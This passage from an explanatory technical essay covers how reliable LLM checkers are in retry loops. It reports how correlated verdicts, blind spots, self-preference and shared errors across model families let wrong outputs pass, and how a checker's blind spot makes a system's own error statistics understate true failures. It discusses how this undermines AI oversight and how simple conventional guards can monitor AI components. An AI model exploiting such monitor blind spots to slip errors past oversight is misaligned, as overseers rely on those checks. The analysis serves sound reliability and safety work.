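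Sometimes a full end-to-end check is possible only after the system has acted. Samani and Atkeson point out that a validator can confirm that a robot's plan is valid before the robot moves, but whether the plan accomplishes the task is clear only once the robot carries it out.

In other cases nobody has a complete statement of what the user wants. Aletheia correctly solved Erdős problem 75, a nontrivial problem, as the database stated it. The database had copied the wording accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then told Feng and colleagues that the paper's formulation was flawed and was not the intended problem. Erdős died in 1996, so mathematicians have to work out what he meant to ask from the surrounding literature.

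## When the checker misses the errors the generator makes

A checker's false acceptance rate, α, is an average over a set of wrong outputs, so it can vary greatly with the kinds of errors in that set. Suppose a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers caused by arithmetic slips and 80% of those caused by misreading the question. On a benchmark where 95% of the wrong answers are slips and the rest misreadings, its α is about 5%. For a generator whose errors are split evenly between the two, the same checker's α is about 40%.

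A language model's mistakes, unlike noise on a link, tend to be plausible, and a checker that learned from similar text may accept a mistake for the same reason the generator made it. The relevant α for a retry loop is therefore the one measured on its own generator's errors.

Even that figure is incomplete if a system checks each output more than once. Two checkers might each accept 10% of a generator's wrong outputs on a single check. Checker A has a 10% chance of accepting any wrong output each time it checks, while checker B always accepts the same tenth of them and always rejects the rest. If an output has to pass two checks by the same checker, A lets 1% of the wrong outputs through, but B still lets through 10%. That tenth is a *blind spot*, a kind of error that the generator makes and the checker accepts nearly every time.

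### Each check faces the survivors of the last

Aksu's odds law, by which k checks multiply the odds of correctness by (β/α)^k, assumes a checker like A. Aksu left open what happens when checks share some of their errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a simple theory of this case. Each wrong output has its own α, the chance that the checker accepts it, and α varies between outputs according to some distribution G. For a given output, the verdicts are independent draws, as when one model is run repeatedly at a temperature above zero.

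Assume for now that the checker accepts every correct output, so β = 1. The share of correct answers among those that pass k checks then follows in three steps:

1. A share p of the outputs is correct, and all of these pass.
2. A wrong output passes all k checks with probability α^k.
3. Over all the generator's wrong outputs, the share that passes is the average of α^k, written m_k.

Hence

r_k = p / (p + (1 − p) m_k)

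Together, k checks multiply the odds of correctness by 1/m_k. If every wrong output had the same α, m_k would equal α^k and the odds law would hold. If α varies, the average of α^k is larger than the k-th power of the average α, because the few outputs with a high α account for a growing share of the average as k increases. Only the errors that earlier checks missed reach the later ones, much as later retries are left with the hard problems.

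The correlation between verdicts, ρ_v, measures how much α varies. It has the same form as the correlation across retries:

ρ_v = Var(α) / (ᾱ(1 − ᾱ))

where ᾱ is the average α. In Han's main example, half of the candidates are right, ᾱ is 0.3 and ρ_v is 0.3, with α following a Beta distribution.

| Checks | Wrong outputs reaching the last check that it accepts | r if verdicts were independent | r with ρ_v = 0.3 |
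|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 74% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 86% | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The first check stops 70% of the wrong outputs, while the tenth stops only 14% of those that reach it. The share of wrong answers is 20 times what the independent formula predicts after five checks, and about 3,000 times after ten. Both columns start from the same value, so someone who measured only a single check would not see the difference.

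For a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, m_k falls as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b), when k is large, rather than exponentially. The exponent b is small when many errors have an α close to 1. In this example b is 1.63, so doubling the number of checks eventually divides the share of wrong answers by about three. If the verdicts were independent, each additional check would divide it by slightly more than three. Reaching 99.9% takes about 65 checks at a ρ_v of 0.3, compared with six independent checks.

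### The ceiling that blind spots set

A Beta distribution still lets r approach 100%, because every error has some chance of failing the next check. A true blind spot takes that away. Suppose the checker always accepts 10% of the wrong outputs. Then m_k can never fall below 0.1, and with half of the candidates right, r can never exceed 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If B is the share of wrong outputs in the blind spot, the ceiling is

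r_max = p / (p + (1 − p)B)

No number of checks or retries can multiply the odds that a returned answer is correct by more than 1/B. If the blind spot contains 10% of wrong outputs (B = 10%), the limit is a factor of ten, barely more than the 9.5 that a single check with β = 0.95 and α = 0.10 provides. With the same B, if the generator solves a problem 5% of the time, at most 34% of the returned answers can be correct. For 99.9% of them to be correct at p = 50%, the blind spot may contain no more than one wrong output in 1,000.

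### How extra checks can lower reliability

Real checkers also reject some correct outputs, and they may reject some kinds more often than others. For example, a valid but unusual program may fail repeatedly. An additional check therefore raises r only if, among outputs that passed the earlier checks, correct ones pass it more often than wrong ones.

Han's second example keeps the same wrong outputs but lets β vary between correct outputs, with an average of 67%:

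| Checks | Correct outputs reaching the last check that it accepts | Wrong outputs reaching the last check that it accepts | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 69% | 51% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 75% | 74% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 81% | 86% | 75.1% |
| 20 | 87% | 92% | 62.3% |

The fifth check is the last that helps. After that, the surviving wrong outputs pass more easily than the surviving correct ones, and r eventually falls towards zero. A β above α is enough for every check to help under independence, but guarantees only that the first check helps when the rates are uneven. Whether r rises or falls in the long run depends on whether the outputs that nearly always pass are mostly correct or mostly wrong.

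Additional checks eventually do harm even if the false rejection rate is uniform. If the checker accepts every correct output 95% of the time and α varies as in the example, this happens after about 30 checks, because by then the surviving wrong outputs pass more than 95% of the time.

Han suggests that false rejections only cause delays in a retry loop, because the generator can replace a rejected correct output. But retries leave r unchanged, so the decline appears in a retry loop too. The loop also slows down as checks are added. In this example, it needs about nine attempts per answer with five checks and about 120 with twenty.

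Real checkers seem to reject correct answers more often on some problems than on others. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On harder problems, the checkers accepted fewer of the correct answers, and their acceptance rates varied more from problem to problem. The checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so their own mistakes led them to reject correct answers. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained such a mistake.

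Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, which followed the assumed distributions. In one test, a model fitted to eight verdicts per wrong output predicted an r of 95.4% after five checks, and the true value was 95.3%. This confirms that the estimation method works if the assumptions hold. Whether real checkers follow a Beta distribution is an open question, but the slowdown occurs under any distribution in which α varies between errors.

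### How strongly repeated verdicts agree

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured the correlation between real models' repeated verdicts. Seven open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether 250 responses to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each response ten times with each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.7. One prompt left out the reference answer, so the model had to solve the problem itself.

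The correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93 on the 150 responses from the balanced part of the benchmark, where about half were correct. Zhang and Martinez calculated it separately for correct and incorrect responses, so it does not simply reflect the models' ability to tell the two apart. Ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, by the usual formula for correlated samples. There was no apparent relation between the correlation and model size.

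With the standard prompt, the median correlation was 0.80. The next table puts values in this range into Han's formula, again with half of the candidates right, an average α of 0.3 and no false rejections:

| ρ_v | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.9% | 91.7% | 99.8% | 99.999% |
| 0.3 | 76.9% | 86.7% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| 0.5 | 76.9% | 83.7% | 90.4% | 93.8% |
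| 0.8 | 76.9% | 79.5% | 82.2% | 84.0% |

At a correlation of 0.8, ten checks achieve less than two independent ones, so Han's main example is optimistic by comparison. Asking the checker to rate each item's difficulty did not help much in locating the errors it would repeat. The ratings explained at most 35% of the excess variation between items, and less than 15% for most models.

Zhang and Martinez do not claim that these values transfer to other tasks or to proprietary models. Only 26 of the 250 responses came from one of the seven judge models, so the experiment also doesn't show what happens when a model checks its own errors.

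### Errors in a model's own answer

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared how often models correct an error in the user's message with how often they correct the same error in their own partly written answer, with everything else identical. On a set of school mathematics problems, 14 open models without extended reasoning corrected an average of 88.1% of the errors in the user's message, but only 18.3% of those in their own answers. Across three sets of problems, moving an error into the model's own answer lowered the correction rate by 64.5%.

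The 64.5% is a relative drop in the correction rate for errors that Tsui inserted, not the share of a model's own errors that survive self-checking, as Han cites it. When Tsui showed models errors they had really made, but presented them as the user's, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch.

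The effect Tsui isolated also seems easy to reduce. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the effect by 89.3%, and it was small or reversed in reasoning models, whose training includes examples of finding and correcting mistakes. The effect matters less for a retry loop, because a separate checking call already presents the output as something to judge. It matters more whether a model acting as checker accepts its own errors more readily than comparable errors from other models.

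Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with questions about medical images. Six open models answered questions from five data sets and then checked their own answers in a new conversation. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. They also accepted slightly more than 80% of their correct answers, a figure inferred from their balanced accuracy (the average of the acceptance rate for correct answers and the rejection rate for wrong ones). Passing such a check therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only about 1.15.

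A high acceptance rate could just mean that the checkers were lenient, so Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had produced them. Their statistical analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the checkers were and how convincing each generator's errors were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A checker that accepts half of comparable errors from other models would accept 70% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 90% at 8.53.

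The checkers often seem to have accepted an error because they would have made it themselves. When Jin and colleagues asked the models to answer the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, the models gave the same or a compatible answer in 79.0% of cases. Some of this repetition would happen by chance, because many questions of this kind have only a few possible answers. Language models that act as judges can also prefer text they wrote themselves, and hiding the author's name does not hide the wording. But that preference can't explain the repeated answers, because the models were not shown any earlier answer to prefer.

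Feeding such verdicts back to the generator can preserve errors. In a loop with five rounds of answering and checking, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the data set, ended up wrong and accepted. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% without the loop to 38.6% with it.

A narrower check worked better, even with the same model. The model first answers the question again without seeing the proposed answer, and the difference between the two answers determines which feature of the image to examine. A new run then describes that feature without seeing either answer, and the proposed answer is accepted or rejected based on that description. This lowered the average false acceptance rate to 39.5%. It also rejected more correct answers, but passing the check now multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 1.6, up from about 1.15.

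That is still a weak check. The models were small and poorly suited to the task, and for five of them the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical ones. Models may also favor their own errors less when they are larger or when the checker can calculate the answer.

### Better generators make errors that are harder to catch

A checker that doesn't share the generator's weaknesses can still miss errors because they are subtle. The judge mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-72B in the study by Zhou and colleagues, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the other checkers showed the same pattern in all three subject areas.

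Weaker generators often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. Stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed with a separate model that surface errors become rarer as generators improve.

Faulty answer keys could account for part of the difference. A strong model makes few real errors, so a larger share of its apparent errors are correct answers that the key marks wrong, and a checker is right to accept those. This seems unlikely to explain the whole drop from 68% to 17%.

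Checking helped weak and medium generators most. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points without a checker. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. With the strongest generators, GPT-4o was little better as a checker than a small 7-billion-parameter model, because both checkers missed most of the generators' errors.

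Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied the same problem in *cascades*, which save money by having a cheap model answer every query and a stronger model replace only the answers that a checker rejects. When GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, checked answers to school mathematics problems, α rose from 12% for a generator with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. The differences among the three largest generators, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, were within the margin of error.

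If β stays the same, a rise in α from 12% to 55% makes a passed check 4.6 times weaker as evidence that an answer is right. The larger generator still gives a higher r if its odds of being right before the check are more than 4.6 times those of the smaller one.

Stronger checkers missed fewer errors. On hard mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter generator, α fell from 42% with GPT-4o mini to between 5% and 9% with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. But GPT-4.1 also rejected some correct answers: it rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a low α takes away the savings, because every rejection means paying for an answer from the stronger model.

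The same figures are more favorable for a retry loop. They imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 85% of the correct answers, so passing the check multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 17. After a false rejection, the loop needs only another attempt by the cheap model and another check. Whether the loop saves money then depends mainly on the price of checking every attempt with GPT-4.1.

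Rajput and colleagues also showed how a checker's blind spot distorts a system's own error statistics. They ran a cascade with a 7-billion-parameter generator and GPT-4o mini as the checker. The checker's estimate of the error rate in delivered answers stayed near 3%, while the true rate, measured against the answer key, ranged from 14% to 32%. The true rate varied because retraining between rounds made the generator worse. The researchers ran this training only once, so another run could give different results, but even without retraining the true error rate was about 13%. A checker that has accepted an error once will probably accept it again, so rechecking delivered answers with the same checker reveals little.

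### Measuring the correlation between verdicts

Measuring ρ_v requires wrong outputs that somebody has identified by other means, such as an answer key, a thorough test suite or an expert. Han proposes the following procedure:

1. Run the generator on tasks with known answers and collect its own wrong outputs, not invented errors or those of other models.
2. Run the checker at least twice on each wrong output, at the temperature used in practice, and record how often it accepts.
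3. Calculate ᾱ, the share of all verdicts that are acceptances, and m_2, the share of wrong outputs that pass both checks.
4. Calculate ρ_v = (m_2 − ᾱ²) / (ᾱ(1 − ᾱ)).

Suppose a developer checks 1,000 wrong outputs twice each. The checker accepts 153 of them both times, 294 once and 553 never. It accepts 600 times in 2,000 verdicts, so ᾱ is 0.3. The fraction accepted both times, m_2, is 0.153, so ρ_v is (0.153 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, only about 90 wrong outputs would have passed twice.

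Two verdicts per output are enough to estimate ρ_v. In Han's simulation, where the true value was 0.30, two verdicts gave an estimate of 0.27, and three or more gave almost exactly 0.30. If ρ_v is low, more checks are a cheap way to raise r. If it is high, the money is better spent on a check that uses different evidence, such as running the code or looking up a source. A different model may also help, to the extent that its errors are independent.

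A developer can repeat the measurement on correct outputs to see whether β varies too, and so whether many checks could lower r. They can also test the theory directly by fitting the distribution to a few verdicts per output, then comparing its predictions with the results of more checks on the same outputs.

Inferring the error rates from how often the verdicts agree, without using labels, can underestimate them. Zhang and Martinez tested a standard statistical method that does this on the assumption that verdicts are independent. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and data set they tested, its 95% intervals for α missed the true value and it underestimated the total error rate. When a checker repeats the same mistake ten times, the agreement counts as evidence of accuracy under this method.

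Zhang and Martinez propose a corrected method that also estimates the correlation. Without labels, it needs at least five verdicts per item. In simulations with very high correlations, it still considerably underestimated the error rates.

The ceiling is much harder to measure than ρ_v because measuring it requires distinguishing errors that always pass from errors that almost always pass. Han compared two simulated checkers. One accepted a tenth of the wrong outputs every time, which gives a ceiling of 91%. The other accepted each output in that tenth 97% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 100%. With five verdicts per output, the results were nearly indistinguishable, since an error with an α of 97% still passes all five checks 86% of the time. With 50 verdicts, such an error passes every check only 22% of the time, so the two checkers were easy to tell apart.

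A small blind spot also takes many labelled errors to find. If one in 1,000 wrong outputs falls in the blind spot, a sample of 1,000 errors has a 37% chance of including none of them. With a fixed budget, checking more errors a few times each gives a better estimate of ρ_v, but estimating the ceiling also requires many verdicts on each error. For a system that will use only five checks, the exact ceiling matters little, because errors that pass each check 97% of the time will mostly pass all five. The simplest test for such a system is to run five checks on each error in a sample of known errors and count how many pass all five.

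## Whether different models supply independent errors

When a generator and its checker share blind spots, the usual remedy is to use a different model, either to take over generation after the first model fails or to check the first model's outputs. In both roles, the second model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they tried to improve reliability by writing several versions of the same program.

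### Writing the same program more than once

A *recovery block* is a retry loop that runs a different version of a routine on each try. The computer runs the first version and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the computer restores its data to the earlier state and runs a second version, written by someone else. Switching versions matters because a program with a logic bug usually fails again on the same input.

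*N-version programming* replaces the acceptance test with a vote. Separate programmers write N versions of a program from one specification. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority result. As with von Neumann's majority organ, the gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

A disagreement between two versions of a program can signal an error. The Airbus A310 ran two differently written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish railway signals turned red when two programs disagreed. But comparing outputs can't detect an error if both programs make the same mistake.

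Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

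Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the two would have been expected to fail together less than once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

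### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed whenever the second did.

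Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone. The students had named similar difficulties in a questionnaire. Another possible explanation is that compilers and tests catch most one-off slips, so the remaining faults come mainly from shared misconceptions.

When some inputs are harder than others, programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers have nothing in common, just as retries of a single model are correlated. Suppose each program has a 7% chance of failing on each of the hardest 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.07%, as in the experiment. Two programs then fail together on 49 inputs in a million, 100 times as many as if their failures were independent.

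Supporters of N-version programming blamed the result on how the students had developed the programs. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led team had since also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, using 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes that experiment.

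Diversity still reduced failures in both experiments:

| Experiment | Average failure rate of one version | Average failure rate of three versions with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 versions | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| NASA, 20 versions | 0.6% | 0.02% |

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17. If failures had been independent, three versions voting together would have failed about once in a million times, but the actual rate was about 40 times higher.

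For decades, the cost of writing extra versions of a program largely confined N-version programming to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again because language models have made programs so cheap to write.

### How often two language models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

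Random picking is a low baseline, since some wrong options tempt almost everyone. But a shared error does the same harm in a retry loop whether it comes from similar training or a tempting option. Suppose a checker solves each question itself and accepts an output only if the answers match. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, its false acceptance rate α is 30%.

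More accurate models agreed more often when wrong. On Helm, two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy shared wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, higher accuracy added about 5 points, having the same developer 6.6, and having the same base architecture 7.6.

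Choosing models from different developers also doesn't guarantee independent errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

They also graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and models from its own developer sometimes gained the most. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity between models after correcting for accuracy. It too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that model judges favor models that resemble them. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana,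 2026), it also found that similarity makes weaker models less useful for supervising the training of stronger ones.

Sometimes models agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. Six of the seven had an incorrect key or more than one correct option. Such cases were exceptional, but they mean that a person needs to check near-unanimous errors before counting them as shared failures.

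### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel of judges from several developers might make more independent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, where a family is a group of related models from one developer. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority choice of 100 people.

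The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the actual panel. It equals n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the formula given earlier for repeated attempts at a benchmark problem, where n is now the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective number of votes for nine judges is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

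The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had voted independently with the same individual error rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar data sets, the best judge beat the panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

A retry loop would more likely require all nine judges to agree. They agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors were independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The odds of being right were about 2 to 1 for a single judge and 10 to 1 for a unanimous panel, only a fivefold improvement.

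Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so the judges may share a defensible reading that most people did not choose. Ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the panel was worth only 2.0 independent votes on a separate task with fixed correct answers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, similarly found that a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth 2.6 votes. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so a panel can help even when its judges' errors are correlated.

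### Problems that every model fails

Voting also cannot help when every model gets a problem wrong. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model failed the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500 (5.2%), so no method that chooses among their answers could have scored above 94.8%.

Chen calculated how often all the models should fail together, given how often each pair failed together. The result was 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. Pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a larger group fails together, so anyone planning to use many models has to count joint failures directly.

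The 5.2% may be too high. The best single model scored 83.6%, while leading models usually score well above 90% on MATH-500. Chen acknowledges that the automatic grading can penalize long-winded answers. Faulty answer keys could also account for some of the 17 problems.

A second experiment avoids some of these doubts. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with answer options and then without. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed the same 10 questions. When dozens of models choose among a few options, some will be right by luck, so multiple-choice tests exaggerate how much a different model can contribute.

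In Chen's data, the best model solved 83.6% of the mathematics problems, but 94.8% were solved by at least one of the 67 models. To gain those 11 points, a system has to recognize the correct answer when a model produces it. Simple voting often did worse than the best model, because weaker models outvoted it. Four programs that tried to predict the best model for each question gained almost nothing on a separate, easier set. A retry loop with a reliable checker doesn't need to make that prediction, since it can try one model after another until an answer passes.

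Chen compared repeated samples from one model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. The correlation of errors was 0.80 between the repeated samples and 0.42 between the different models. If every model fails on 20% of the problems, two attempts with correlation ρ both fail with probability 0.04 + 0.16ρ. After a failure, a second attempt would therefore succeed 16% of the time with the same model and 46% of the time with a different one. Either attempt would succeed 80% of the time if failures were independent. Switching models is therefore much better than a plain retry if the second model is about as good as the first.

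### Checking with a model from another family

Several of these studies compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families:

| Study and task | Correlation of errors, same family | Correlation of errors, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
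| Chen, harder multiple-choice questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

On average, models from different families are always less correlated than models from the same family, but most of the correlation remains. There are also exceptions among individual pairs. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

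Gorbett and colleagues also measured how much this lower correlation helps a checker. They tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Two probes from the same model family both accepted the same 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two probes from different families. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for pairs from the same family. Among individual pairs, the figure ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

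The reason is that the shared error rate depends on accuracy as well as correlation. If two checkers have false acceptance rates α₁ and α₂, the share of wrong outputs that both accept is

α₁α₂ + ρ√(α₁(1 − α₁)α₂(1 − α₂))

If two checkers each accept 20% of wrong outputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of wrong outputs pass both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one checker with one that accepts only 10% of wrong outputs reduces it to 6.3%. A more accurate checker from the same model family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

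Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models separately about contradictory claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted a false claim together. On three data sets, typically between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this test could certify that between 2% and 11% were false. The test can't detect a shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

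### Disagreement as a sign of error

Disagreement between models is still informative. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures it by feeding the first model's answer to a second model and recording the probability the second model assigns to each token, rather than asking it for a verdict. A low probability means the second model was unlikely to produce that answer itself. For example, when Llama-3-8B wrongly gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, Qwen2.5-7B assigned that year a low probability.

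Gorbett and Jana measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50%. On a broad set of exam questions, the rate was 59% using the first model's own uncertainty and 73% using the second model's surprise. When a Qwen model of about the same size checked answers by OLMo-7B, the rates were 50% and 90%. So a checker can detect a generator's confident errors without being larger than the generator.

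On some sets of trivia questions, however, the generator's own uncertainty was the better signal. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The method may work less well for stronger models, since they share more of their errors.

It may also be possible to choose models for their differences. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared how 38 models answered 100 open-ended prompts. They compressed pairs of responses together and separately. If two responses take up much less space when compressed together, they share patterns. They then removed the part of this similarity that length and character frequency could explain.

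Models that were less alike by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. When five models decided by majority vote, highly diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for other panels whose members were equally accurate. The diverse panels avoided about one wrong answer in ten, and choosing them required no labelled examples. Tieman and Markou attribute the modest effect partly to how similar today's models are.

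### Ranking the sources of independence

Checks can be ranked by how much they share with the generator:

| Check | What it shares with the generator | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, sampled again | Everything except the random draws | Measured: correlation of 0.80 in Chen's comparison |
| Another model of the same family | Developer, and often training data and methods | Measured: 0.36 to 0.53 |
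| A model from another family | Much public text, similar methods and common misconceptions | Measured: 0.26 to 0.46 on average |
| Running the code, measuring a result or looking up a record | Possibly the reading of the task and the choice of what to test | Mainly argued |
| A formal proof | Possibly the reading of the task that went into the formal statement | Argued from how proof checkers work |

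The first three rows use the same kind of measurement on different tasks and models. The gap between repeated samples and different models is large, but the gap between families is small enough that individual pairs can reverse the order.

No comparable correlation is available for the last two rows. The argument for them is that a computer runs a program rather than predicting what it should do, so a plausible explanation cannot affect the result. The earlier Blocksworld experiment supports this, since retrying helped when a rule-based validator checked the plans but not when GPT-4 judged its own.

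Running code is a less independent check if the generator also writes the tests. A model that has misread the task will probably expect the wrong result in its tests too. Human testers have a similar problem. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They suggest that people who construct test data make the same mistakes as the programmers. The expected results should therefore come from a source other than the generator, as should the formal statement to be proved when the check is a proof.

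This ranking is based only on independence. A short test suite may be completely independent of the generator and still miss most of its errors, while a strong model from the same family may catch many of them. To choose between checks, a developer has to measure how many of the generator's errors each one accepts, alone and combined with the others.

### Simple guards around AI components

Such measurements cannot establish very low failure rates. If a system must fail no more than once in a billion uses, even millions of tests without a joint failure don't show that its parts fail independently enough. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify assuming that software versions fail independently at this level of reliability, and that other arguments for the assumption are too weak.

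Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, propose relying on AI components as little as possible. Engineers of critical systems normally supplement tests with a nearly complete understanding of how the design works, but nobody has that understanding of a trained model. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want simpler components, some of them conventionally engineered and highly assured, to monitor the AI component while it runs and stop harmful actions.

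A model might propose settings for a machine, and a short conventional program might reject any setting outside fixed limits. Engineers can analyze such a program in full and show that it rejects every such setting, however the model arrived at it, so they don't need to estimate how the program's errors correlate with the model's.

This kind of guard protects against specific harms, but it doesn't make the output correct, since a setting can be within the limits and still be wrong for the job. It also needs a clear safety requirement and something safe to do after a refusal, which for an aircraft in flight means having a backup, since it can't stop as a train can.

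The problem is hardest when the guard itself has to interpret the world. For example, a guard that keeps a self-driving car away from other vehicles has to recognize them, which usually requires machine learning. For these cases, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers, with simpler or different systems monitoring the AI-based guards and conventional components as the last layer. They use diversity to reduce the trust placed in any one AI component, but don't assume that the components fail independently.

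## Long tasks: what to repeat, where to check, and actions that cannot be repeated

In the examples so far, each attempt was a complete answer to one problem. Developers also use models for tasks of hundreds or thousands of steps, where each step builds on the last. After a failure, the system can repeat a single step, a block of steps or the whole task, and this choice can change the computation needed by a factor of tens of thousands.

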